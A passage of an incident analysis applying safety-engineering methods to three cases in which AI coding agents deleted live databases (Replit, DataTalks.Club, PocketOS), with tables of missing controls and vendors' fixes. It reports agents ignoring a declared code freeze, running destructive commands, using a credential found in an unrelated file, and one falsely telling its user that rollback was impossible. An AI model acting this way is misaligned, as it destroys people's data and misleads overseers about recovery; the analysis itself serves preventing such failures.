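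Three hazards made these losses possible. The agent could destroy live data without any check outside the model, the software could change while its owner believed it was frozen, and the owner could receive false information about the data. Five safety constraints would have prevented these hazards. The wording is reconstructed, and Replit may have used other terms internally.

| Constraint | Rule |
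|---|---|
| Separation | An agent working on the development version cannot change live data |
| Approval | No command destroys stored data until a person has seen what it will destroy and agreed |
| Freeze | Once the user declares a freeze, the platform rejects changes until the user lifts it |
| Recovery | The user can return the data to an earlier state by a means the agent cannot destroy |
| Feedback | The user can find out what happened to the data, and whether it is recoverable, without relying on the agent |

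### The control structure

The records were at the bottom of the structure, in a database that Replit hosted with Neon, a company that runs Postgres databases. Above the database server were the project's scripts and database tools, then the harness, then the model. Lemkin instructed the model. Replit's product engineers designed the harness and its default settings, and Replit's management decided what to sell and to whom. Anthropic trained the model, if press reports are right. Regulators, courts and insurers are above both companies.

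Lemkin's commands passed through the model and the harness to the database, and the results came back the same way. He could also open the app, the database pane or the project history himself, but he ran the project mainly by chatting with the agent. The agent that had deleted the data was therefore also his main source of information about the deletion.

### The database and its backups

Tianzhou, who writes for the database-control company Bytebase, points out that the database server accepted the destructive command because the agent's connection allowed it to drop tables. Tianzhou recommends never giving an agent a production credential. Replit could not follow that advice or enforce least privilege in July 2025, before it split its database. The agent has to create and alter tables to build apps, and heise online reported that preview, testing and production all used the same database,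 so every permission the agent needed for development also applied to the live data.

The database tool could also have stopped the command. Lemkin's unpublished db:push script may well have called Drizzle, which Replit later adopted for its own database updates. Drizzle's push command compares the tables in the code with those in the database, then writes and runs the commands needed to make the database match the code.

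Tianzhou calls db:push "a wrapper around `DROP` and `CREATE`", which overstates the danger, because the command changes nothing where the code and the database match. If the script did call Drizzle, a mismatch must have made it remove data, but there is no public record of what the mismatch was.

Drizzle has an option that prints the planned changes without applying them and another, called force, that accepts all data loss in advance. It is unknown whether Lemkin's script used force. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools for many such accidents. Madden notes that when a warning blocks an unattended run, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Madden works for Prisma, which sells a competing tool without a general reset command. The argument is a good reason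 not to rely on warnings to stop agents, but there is no evidence that the agent saw one before it deleted Lemkin's data.

The backups worked. Two months before the deletion, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described how Replit's rollback restored code and data together. Neon kept a history of all changes to a database, typically for up to 7 days. It could use that history to create a branch, a working copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, without first copying all the data. A rollback replaced the current database with such a branch. Dropping a table would therefore add a change to the history and leave the earlier state intact. The agent's database account probably could not alter or delete that history, which would explain why the data survived.

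Replit had thus enforced the recovery constraint, but the agent gave Lemkin false feedback about recovery when it told him that rollback was impossible. Reading the manual, as The Stack suggested he should have done, might not have corrected this. Replit's quick-start page described a rollback as affecting "your entire development environment", which included the live data because the platform had only one database. A user who assumed that production was separate could have read the page carefully and still concluded that rollback would not help.

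### The harness and the freeze

The harness had to check each requested command against the rules in force. It ran a destructive command during a freeze without prompting Lemkin for approval, probably because the freeze was not among the rules it could enforce.

The model received the freeze only as a text instruction, so the freeze depended entirely on the model's compliance. Tianzhou describes such a rule as "a request, not a lock". Repeating the instruction in capital letters may have made compliance more likely, but it did not add a second control.

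This remains an inference without access to the code of Replit's harness, but the evidence for it is strong. Lemkin's second freeze also failed, and he wrote in his SaaStr retrospective that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Masad responded by promising a new mode for planning and chat, and did not say that a lock had malfunctioned.

Until that mode existed, Lemkin could not discuss the project with the agent without giving it the chance to act. A person who orders a freeze usually still has questions about the software, and every question Lemkin asked started a session in which the agent could run commands.

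Replit used technical barriers elsewhere. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes a Replit post announcing that the company was isolating its agent at the operating-system level so that it could not accidentally erase key files. This measure follows the same principle as the separation constraint but protects files instead of records. It would not have stopped db:push, because this kind of sandbox allows database commands through as network traffic. Tianzhou argues that a check has to read the database command and reject destructive ones on production, whoever sends them. Such a check could also have enforced the database part of the freeze.

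### The model

The model was responsible for requesting only commands that its instructions allowed and for reporting their results accurately. The instruction file required it to show Lemkin the change first, but by its own account it requested db:push without doing so. It later gave him false information about recovery.

The missing documentation that Masad acknowledged helps explain why the agent was wrong about rollback, but not why it answered confidently. A model that followed the freeze more reliably would have been less likely to delete the database, but the model could not enforce the freeze against its own mistakes.

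### The user

Lemkin had to decide what to entrust to the agent and set its limits. He declared a freeze, asked to see proposed changes, and had begun isolating each day's work after earlier problems. As far as the record shows, he did not create a second database or arrange a backup outside Replit. He also kept using the agent after it had overwritten the app's database several days earlier.

These omissions are easier to understand given that he was not a programmer and did not know that the preview and the live app shared a database. A few customers had already separated their databases by opening an account with an outside provider and giving the agent the new address, but they had to know that this was necessary. TechTarget reported that Replit billed the product on its website as "the safest place for vibe coding". On another page, *Secure vibe coding made simple*, Replit promised apps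 that were "secure, by default".

Lemkin was probably not watching when the command ran. Press accounts from July 2025 give no hour, but Tianzhou gives 4:26 AM, without a time zone. A warning that disappeared after a few seconds would not have helped him. An approval rule would have had to hold the command until he returned and show him in plain language which records the command would delete.

### Replit's engineers and managers

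Replit's product engineers were responsible for safe default settings. They had released an agent with write access to a database that also held live data. According to Plushcap's summary of a later engineering post, a single database made changes simpler but created risks when developers deployed their apps. With two databases, someone has to copy each change in table structure from one to the other, which can fail. A non-programmer would find that hard to manage, so the default had a sensible purpose.

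Replit knew of the danger before July. According to Plushcap, the post announcing the agent's isolation also announced separate databases for development and production. Soto linked to that post on 21 May 2025, two months before the deletion. This evidence is a third party's summary, but it fits with the fact that Masad was able to begin the rollout within days. The accident probably hastened a change that Replit had already planned, so press reports that present the separation as a response to the accident are only partly right.

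In CAST terms, the company had identified the hazard but had not yet put the control in place. Nobody has explained publicly why the recovery feature shipped in May while the separation did not. The engineers may have needed the time to make transfers between the databases reliable. In the meantime, the company could have displayed a prominent notice that the agent could change live data, or required approval for destructive database commands, but no source mentions either measure.

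Management had to decide whether the product was ready for a changing customer base. Masad told Semafor that Replit no longer cared about professional coders. In another Semafor interview, he said of whether users had to know how to set up a database, "It does it all for you." Replit likewise told developers in its release notes that they could focus on their app "while Agent handles the database details".

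These statements matter for responsibility as well as marketing. A professional team normally brings its own controls, including a second database, code review and someone who knows where the backups are. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations could enforce the governance models that professional developers already know. That advice suits a company with developers, but a lone customer without technical training has no such model to enforce. Once Replit offered to handle the database for such customers, only Replit could supply the missing controls.

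Commercial pressure may have contributed. In Sacra's *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, the interviewee recalls that early customers built apps on Replit and then moved them to other companies' servers. Replit developed its own hosting partly to keep those customers, so a platform for experiments came to hold live data too. Lemkin wrote in July 2025 that Replit's vibe coding product was only nine months old, and a16z's *Replit's CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026) put the company's annual revenue at $250 million the following April. Growth may have outpaced safety work, but no public document shows that anyone at Replit postponed the separation for commercial reasons.

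Lemkin's public complaint about the earlier overwrite and the agent's letter of apology also gave Replit some warning. It is unknown whether anyone there treated these as safety reports. A company selling an agent to the public needs a way to recognise such reports and restrict the agent while staff investigate.

### The model developer

If the model was one of Anthropic's, Anthropic was responsible for training it, testing it and telling vendors about its limits. Anthropic probably could not see which database a customer's connection led to. Replit could, but it did not control the model's training. The two companies therefore needed to share information about how the model behaved inside Replit's harness. The public record does not show whether they did, and it does not show that Anthropic did anything unsafe.

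| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe or missing action | Absent control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database server | Carry out only permitted commands | Accepted the destructive change | Separate live database that the agent could not alter | Shared database on record; account rights inferred |
| Backups | Preserve earlier states | None; the rollback worked | None at this level | On record |
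| Harness | Check commands against the rules | Ran the command during the freeze without asking | Enforced freeze; approval for destructive commands | Inferred from the outcome and from statements by Lemkin and Masad |
| Model | Follow instructions and report accurately | Requested db:push; denied that rollback was possible | Access to documentation on recovery | Command known from the agent's statement; missing documentation confirmed by Replit |
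| Lemkin | Set limits and protect his data | Did not separate the databases; at first accepted the false claim | Notice that live data was exposed; recovery information from outside the agent | On record; absence of a notice inferred |
| Product engineering | Provide safe defaults | Gave the agent write access before separating the databases | Separation, or a temporary approval step | Default on record; reasons unknown |
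| Management | Decide whether the product was ready for its customers | Sold it to non-programmers as safe while separation was pending | Rule tying release to the necessary controls | Marketing on record; decisions inferred |
| Model developer | Train, test and inform vendors | Unknown | Possibly joint tests of freezes in Replit's harness | Unknown |

Several of these gaps made each other worse. The shared database exposed live data to ordinary development work, and many customers did not know that they needed protection. They also gave the agent orders, followed its actions and learned of any damage through a single conversation. Better behaviour by the model or the user would have reduced the risk, but separating the development and live databases would have prevented this loss even if both had made the same mistakes.

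### How Replit's changes match the constraints

The most important change was to keep development and live data in separate databases, which enforces the separation constraint. Replit promised to convert existing apps automatically, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. Replit's *Production databases* states that the agent now sees live data only through a read-only copy. If the agent ran the same destructive command in a development session, it would damage the development data but not the live records.

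The change also fixes part of the approval problem. When a user publishes an app, Replit compares the two databases, flags changes that could remove data, and applies them only after the user agrees. The user can first test the app on a temporary copy of production.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because it can redesign tables in development and the new design reaches production when the user publishes it. Replit warns that publishing will delete the data in a renamed column or table unless the user confirms that it was only renamed. The user must therefore understand a question about database structure, which is hard for the customers Replit has been seeking. The temporary copy helps only if they notice that something is missing from it.

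Planning mode enforces part of the freeze constraint. In an announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit describes Plan Mode as a space for discussing and outlining tasks without changing the codebase. It lets users ask questions without inviting changes, which Lemkin could not do during his freeze. Replit does not explain in the announcement whether the harness withholds the tools for making changes or only instructs the model not to use them. Only withholding the tools would be a control independent of the model.

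One-click restore serves the recovery constraint, but it was less new than Masad's reply might suggest, because the rollback that saved Lemkin's data had existed since May. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* lists it among the features that Replit promoted after the accident. Separating the databases then made recovery more complicated. When there was only one database, a single rollback restored both the code and the live data. Now, according to Replit, a checkpoint rollback never changes production, so to recover both, a user has to restore the database, roll back the code and publish again. Production recovery is on by default, but users can shorten its window to 6 hours or turn it off.

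Access to documentation addresses the feedback constraint. LatestLY quotes Masad's promise to force the agent to search Replit's documentation. This should make a false answer about rollback less likely, but the answer still comes from the agent, and its accuracy depends on the documentation. Replit's pages have conflicted on whether a rollback includes the development database. According to the page on checkpoints and rollbacks, it does so only if the user selects that database, while according to the newer page on data recovery, it does so automatically. The product probably changed, but an agent that found the older page would give the wrong answer.

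In a thread on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a customer complained that the agent still treated development and production as sharing a database, although the customer had documented the new arrangement "every way we can". This is one person's report, but it suggests that access to information is not enough. It also illustrates the value of separating the databases, which protects live data even when the agent is wrong about the setup.

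Users can now get better feedback without the agent. Replit's database tool opens production in read-only mode, so they can look for missing records themselves, and the recovery settings show how far back they can restore. Tianzhou would also have the system that executes commands log what ran and on whose behalf. Lemkin called for similar audit trails in his retrospective. Replit's pages on databases and recovery do not describe such a log.

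### What remained open

The transition took longer than the first announcements suggested, and it confused some customers. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user reported that the label "Development Database" had suddenly appeared on the database pane, although the database held real users' live data. Another user replied that Replit had changed the display before migrating existing apps. A customer who trusted the new label could have allowed the agent to experiment on real records.

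An older form of database sharing lasted until Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. When someone copied an app under Replit's earlier system, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Before the shutdown, an agent working on one app could probably have damaged the other's live data.

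Replit says the agent cannot modify production, but this applies only to the database that Replit manages. An app can also use an outside database through an address that the customer has stored in the project. If the agent can use that address, the outside account's permissions determine what it can do there. Customers who connected a second database before July 2025 to protect themselves may therefore have less protection than those who use Replit's current default.

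Lemkin's main objection was that none of the changes would truly enforce a code freeze. He expected the planned chat mode to solve only part of the problem, although Tom's Hardware took it to mean that a freeze would now hold. Replit's later documentation supports Lemkin. For a published app with a Replit-managed database, the separation provides much of the protection of a freeze, because the agent cannot alter the live data directly and changes to its structure wait for the user's approval. The development version has no equivalent protection. A user can select Plan Mode, but Replit's pages on databases, recovery and checkpoints describe no lock that stays in force across sessions until the user removes it. In Build mode, which remains the default, a freeze still depends on the model following a written instruction to change nothing.

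## Did later database deletions happen the same way?

Replit's separate databases protect only the applications that Replit hosts. In 2026, coding agents deleted live databases at two other small organisations, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. These agents worked directly with commercial cloud services. Both could reach live data that their tasks did not require, and no technical control stopped the destructive command. But the commands reached the live databases by different routes, and separate databases alone would not have prevented either accident.

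### DataTalks.Club and the state file

DataTalks.Club is an online community that teaches data engineering. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. AWS does not appear to have published its own account.

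Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources such as databases, networks and servers. An engineer lists the desired resources in configuration files, and Terraform records the resources it has created in a separate state file. The command "terraform plan" compares the configuration with the state file and shows what would change, "terraform apply" makes the changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file. Replacing the state file therefore changes what "terraform destroy" will delete.

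In February 2026 Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the new site's setup separate. He added the site to the existing Terraform project anyway, which let the two sites share a private network and saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion happened on the evening of 26 February.

1. At about 10 PM the agent ran the plan and apply commands on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the course platform and began to build everything again.
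2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, so that it would delete only those.
4. While the agent worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which Grigorev did not notice.
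5. The agent then wrote that it could not finish this way and would run "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform had created the duplicates, so this seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent continue.
6. At about 11 PM the command deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database's automated snapshots disappeared with it.

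*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) calls the state file stale. It was older than the file it replaced, but it still described the production system, so the command reached production. The newer file probably listed only the duplicates, so if the agent had left it in place, the same command would have done roughly what Grigorev wanted.

### Missing controls at DataTalks.Club

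AWS carried out the deletion because the agent was using credentials that allowed it. Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection, which blocks AWS from deleting a database until someone turns the setting off. The request also included deleting the snapshots, so the customer's ordinary backups had no separate protection.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a person to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. Seeing the course database on that list would have given him a good chance of spotting the mistake.

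Grigorev's harness settings let the agent run Terraform commands and write files, though he has not published the exact permissions. A simple approval prompt might not have helped, because he had already seen the agent's plan and found it reasonable. A useful prompt would have had to show which resources the command would delete.

The model erred in replacing a file that Grigorev had supplied for comparison and in not checking the targets of the destroy command against the duplicates it had found. Its earlier advice to use a separate Terraform project for the new site was sound, because that would have prevented both the duplicates and the confusion over state files.

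Grigorev overruled that advice, kept the only state file on one computer and had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups. He blames himself for the accident. Unlike Lemkin, he knew the technology well, and he said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform. His expertise helped him notice the unexpected list of new resources, but it did not prevent the deletion once he had delegated the cleanup.

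Anthropic supplied both the harness and the model. It is unknown whether Claude Code treated the destroy command as more dangerous than the commands before it, or whether Grigorev's settings overrode such a check.

### How the course data came back

The AWS console showed that a backup had run at 2 AM, but Grigorev could not open it. Around midnight he upgraded to a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. They then found a snapshot on their side that was not visible in the customer's console.

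An internal AWS team restored that snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Nobody has explained publicly why AWS still had the snapshot or how long it would have kept it, so other customers cannot count on AWS having one.

Grigorev then made several changes:

- He stored the Terraform state in S3, AWS's file storage, so that it no longer depends on one computer.
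- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
- He created backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in S3 with earlier versions retained.
- He set up a nightly test that builds a database from the latest backup, runs a query on it and keeps it ready as a replacement.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

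Moving the state file removes the condition that led to the duplicates, but "terraform destroy" is still as dangerous because the file still lists production resources. Grigorev acknowledges that someone with access to the command line can switch off deletion protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review by Jarmak (2026), sets a stricter standard that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete recovery material or shorten how long it is kept. Grigorev does not say whether the new backups are in a separate AWS account. If they are not, their safety depends heavily on his decision to keep agents away from the commands.

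### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted that volume.

The next day, the company's founder, Crane, blamed both Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied through its head of solutions, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on which request deleted the data, and both reproduce it, so the immediate cause is clearer than in the Replit case, where nobody has published the script that the agent ran.

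The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the application for testing changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it searched for an API token, a secret string that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a web request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the identifier of the volume that held the production data. Crane says that the deletion took nine seconds and that it also erased the backups attached to the volume.

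When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, as it was in the Replit case, but nothing in the published request contradicts it.

The deletion affected people outside PocketOS almost immediately. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the newest backup he could use, which was three months old, and spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were no longer in the database.

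### Who was responsible for which control?

**PocketOS** controlled where the token was kept and what the agent could read, and it left the token in a file the agent could open. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Jarmak argues that a list of an agent's permissions must include any credential the agent can find or get from another service, as well as those it is given for the task. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway. A daily one would have reduced the loss from three months of records to one day's.

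Agents in experiments have used stray credentials too. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database and gave small language models accounts with restricted rights. The agents used the planted credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own accounts could not make. Qwen3.5-9B accounted for 20 of those cases, out of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential. The models were much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates are weak evidence about PocketOS, but the trials do show that an agent may use a stray credential when nobody has told it to.

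**Cursor** supplied the harness that ran the request. Crane cites documentation in which Cursor advertises guardrails for blocking commands that might damage a live system, but none stopped this request. Crane does not give the agent's approval settings, so it is unclear whether a control malfunctioned, was switched off or did not cover web requests.

The agent also had written rules, and it quoted two of them afterwards. One was never to guess, and the agent admitted that it had guessed instead of checking. The other prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a disk at a hosting company violates the purpose of the git rule but not its wording. A filter that checked only for dangerous git or database commands would also have missed the deletion request.

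Cursor may have been warned of the danger before this deletion. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as limiting agents to reading until the user approves. In that case, an agent had kept running commands after the user told it not to run anything. Crane does not say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode, so the bug may not explain this deletion.

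Anthropic trained the model but did not decide where PocketOS kept its token or what Railway's API would accept. Nobody had asked the model to delete anything or to look for another credential, so its actions were a more direct cause here than at DataTalks.Club, where the user had requested a deletion. Crane left the model developer's responsibility for a later post.

Railway designed the tokens, the deletion command and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, which customers can narrow further to one environment. The token at PocketOS covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

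A narrower token might still have been dangerous. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains could have allowed the agent to delete a production volume. Crane's demand that customers also be able to limit tokens by operation addresses this problem. A token confined to staging would have protected production but could not have managed production domains.

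Railway already protected against accidental deletion by waiting 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer had deleted through the dashboard. In an engineering post online by February 2026, Abdelwahab showed a simplified version of the program that did this, with delayed deletion as the default. The API command the agent used bypassed that program and deleted the volume without the delay. Abdelwahab says that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API carrying out commands immediately.

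Like Replit before July 2025, Railway had recognised a hazard and developed a control, but the control did not yet cover the way the agent deleted the data. Railway gave users two days to change their minds if they deleted data by clicking a button, but not if a program deleted it.

### Recovery at PocketOS and Railway's changes

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), he announced on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and that the data had been restored within 30 minutes. Cooper gave the same figure in a statement published by Good Morning America. The 30 minutes began when the two men connected, and PocketOS had been without its recent data since Friday afternoon.

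The accounts differ on the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab does not say where the customer's backups were, but writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Neither company has said clearly which copy Railway restored. Jarmak, apparently describing the same accident without naming PocketOS, writes that nobody could recover the backups. Crane believed this too when he first posted, but it turned out to be wrong.

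Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and customers can cancel them during that period. It also delays deleting the backups. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as admitting some fault, although Cooper emphasised a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

Crane had asked for a different control, a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway's delay instead lets automated scripts keep working without a person present. It also protects customers who would have approved the deletion by mistake, as Grigorev might have done. But it only helps if somebody notices the problem within two days. It also applies only to deleting a volume, not to deleting records from a database stored on it, so it would not have stopped a command like the one at Replit.

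Railway was less definite about the token problem. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how the company presents the different types of token. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer still wanted keys with narrower permissions after the accident.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, an interface with a fixed set of tools. The server uses short-lived tokens, and the customer chooses which projects the agent can reach. The fixed tools keep an agent from inventing new kinds of request, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in claiming that they make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

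### The three deletions compared

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential scope | The agent's database connection could change live tables | The agent's cloud access covered the whole course platform | A token found in an unrelated file covered the whole Railway account |
| Separation of environments | One database for development and live data | New website and live course platform in one Terraform project | Staging existed, but the token also worked in production |
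| Confirmation | No enforced approval; only written instructions | Auto-approve skipped Terraform's question; Grigorev saw the plan and did not object | None in Railway's API; Cursor's settings unknown |
| Location of backups | History kept by the database host | Automated snapshots deleted with the database; another copy held inside AWS | On the same volume, according to Crane; disaster backups at another site |
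| Recovery | Lemkin used the rollback feature; data missing for up to two days | AWS support restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours | Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion |

Kaya and colleagues, who also compare these cases, observe that each time the agent could destroy the working copy, but the data survived in an earlier copy the agent could not reach. This supports Jarmak's recommendation to put backups under separate authority, because the surviving copies did not depend on the agent following its instructions.

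Some customers could use those copies more easily than others. Lemkin could restore his data himself with a product feature once he stopped believing the agent. Grigorev and Crane could not see their copies and needed hosting company employees to find or restore the data. Grigorev paid for faster help, and Crane's post had drawn wide attention before Cooper intervened. A customer with less money or publicity might have waited longer. Customers cannot test a provider's internal copy in advance and may not know it exists.

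Recovery was less complete in a July 2026 case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which summarises a developer's Reddit post, reports that Claude Opus 5 gave the database tool Prisma the address of a live Supabase database instead of a disposable "shadow" database. Prisma then dropped all 22 tables. Madden explains that Prisma routinely wipes the shadow database without asking. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most, but not all, of the content.

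The agents' behaviour varied as well. Replit's agent violated an explicit freeze. The agent at DataTalks.Club had a user's permission to delete something but used the wrong list, and the agent at PocketOS decided on its own to make the deletion and which credential to use. Better obedience to instructions would have helped most in the Replit case, and it might have helped at PocketOS, where the agent had a rule against guessing. It would have helped less at DataTalks.Club, where the user saw the agent announce the destroy command and let it proceed.

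The most effective way to prevent deletion also depends on the case. Separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion. DataTalks.Club needed separate Terraform projects, or better still separate cloud accounts, because a second database in the same state file would have disappeared with the first. PocketOS already had a staging environment, so it needed to keep the agent from reaching a credential that could delete production.

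## What did users, agents and vendors wrongly believe?

In all three deletions, somebody gave or allowed a command that would have been reasonable if their beliefs about the system had been correct. In STAMP, such a mistaken belief is a flaw in a controller's process model. Leveson says that model includes how the parts of a system affect each other, the system's current state, and how that state can change. For a database, a controller needs to know that dropping a table removes its rows, that the current connection leads to the live copy, and that someone could point the connection elsewhere. A mistake about any of these can make a routine command destructive.

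### How a process model goes wrong

A process model can be wrong from the start because a designer or trainer supplied it that way, or it can become wrong for lack of feedback. Before the Cali crash, the cockpit displays left out navigation points behind the aircraft, which made it harder for the crew to realise they had already passed the one they were looking for.

Feedback can also mislead. Leveson describes a nuclear plant that replaced its analog alarm display with a digital one. The old display went blank when it failed, but the new one froze, so the operators did not immediately notice that their alarm system had stopped working. Correct feedback may come too late. During the Three Mile Island accident, so many alarms went off that the computer printouts ran hours behind the events.

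Finally, the system can change while the model of it stays the same. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that relied on an assumption about Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 flew a different path and was destroyed shortly after launch.

### Replit: one database and a freeze made of words

Lemkin wrote that he never thought the preview and the live app would share a database. His earlier posts suggest why he assumed they were separate. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his description of 12 July, in which Replit tests the app with some help from the user and "then you push it to production". Pressing the Deploy button did put the app's code live as a separate step, so he was right about the code, but the database was shared. He is not known to have seen anything on screen that would have shown him this.

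He also believed the platform could enforce the freeze. He gave up that belief on 20 July, after the agent had broken a second freeze. The press had the same misunderstanding. Fortune (2025) said the system was in a designated freeze, "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems". The freeze apparently consisted of written instructions to the model.

The agent's account of its own assumptions is less reliable, and the published versions differ in emphasis. In Fortune's version, the agent panicked at empty query results, as if they were a fault to repair. According to Analytics India Magazine, the screenshots also show that it assumed the push would be safe. That assumption would have been sensible if the database was empty, since changing empty tables destroys no records, but an empty query result does not prove that a database is empty.

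People make the same mistake when they take silence as confirmation. Leveson recounts how an air traffic controller who had just come on shift called an aircraft and got no reply. She concluded that it had already switched to the next controller's frequency. Her predecessor had not mentioned the aircraft in the briefing, and the next controller did not call to ask about it, so she took each silence as confirmation. In fact, nobody was in contact with the aircraft.

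The false claim about rollback also has a plausible origin. SaaStr and Masad both said the agent lacked Replit's documentation on recovery, so it would have had to rely on general knowledge from the model's training. On an ordinary database server, nobody can undo a dropped table without a backup. The agent may have assumed the same was true of Replit, which has an unusual rollback feature. Bellay and colleagues describe a related weakness, confabulation, in which an agent makes up data to fill a gap in its information.

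We can only infer what Replit's engineers assumed about their users. A product leader interviewed by Sacra said that most people talk to the chat, look at the resulting app "and then they're done", without opening files. Yet before Replit separated development and production databases, a customer who wanted a second database had to set it up by hand. The default therefore suited users who understood databases better than the typical customer the product leader described. No public document shows whether the engineers overestimated their users, expected the agent to run destructive commands only rarely, or knew the risk and accepted it until the separation was ready.

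### DataTalks.Club: a list that changed

Terraform's state file is a simple process model, a written list of what exists. Grigorev thought the file was in Amazon's online storage, but he had left it on his old computer. This time the feedback worked. He told Rootly that the agent announced a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. But he had set the agent to run commands without asking permission, so it began creating them while he was still thinking about the number.

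Grigorev then told the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. When he gave the agent the old state file for comparison, he thought the cleanup was finished. "I wasn't aware the state had been swapped," he said. He believed the file still listed the duplicates, but it now listed the course platform.

Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake that confused the automation about what was "real". This explains the duplicates better than the loss, because by the time the destroy command ran, Terraform's list was correct and Grigorev was wrong about what it contained.

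The agent's reasoning had a similar gap. According to the account on alexeyondata, it wrote that Terraform had created the resources and so should remove them. But Terraform had also created the production database, so the argument applied equally to what Grigorev wanted to delete and what he wanted to keep. The agent itself had replaced the file and, unlike Grigorev, had probably received the relevant fact during the session, but it did not act on that fact.

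Grigorev wrongly believed that the snapshots AWS made every night would survive the deletion of his database, so he stayed calm when it disappeared. Deleting a managed database can delete its automated snapshots too, which he told Rootly was "completely new information to me".

### PocketOS: a token, a volume and a request

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that he thought the token gave access to web domains, and that nothing in Railway's setup process indicated otherwise. By its own account, the agent thought the volume was a staging volume and did not check whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier.

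Railway built its API to accept any well-formed request with a valid token, because it assumed the callers were engineers or scripts that engineers had written. "A human running a CLI command knows why they're running it," Abdelwahab writes of commands typed into a terminal. He adds that many customers now reach Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more. On this account, the API stayed the same while its users changed, much as with Ariane 5.

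The account is incomplete, because people also had trouble with the same command. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer had two volumes attached to the same folder and deleted one through the API to resolve the conflict. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that the customer deleted the wrong volume, which held the production data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

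Railway's support staff therefore knew about the gap, but its chief executive, Cooper, apparently did not. When Crane reported his loss, Cooper answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible," and said that Railway had tests of AI behaviour (evals) for this. He may have meant the tests that Abdelwahab mentions for Railway's own agent, which works inside the dashboard. Those tests would not have covered a Cursor agent sending requests straight to the API.

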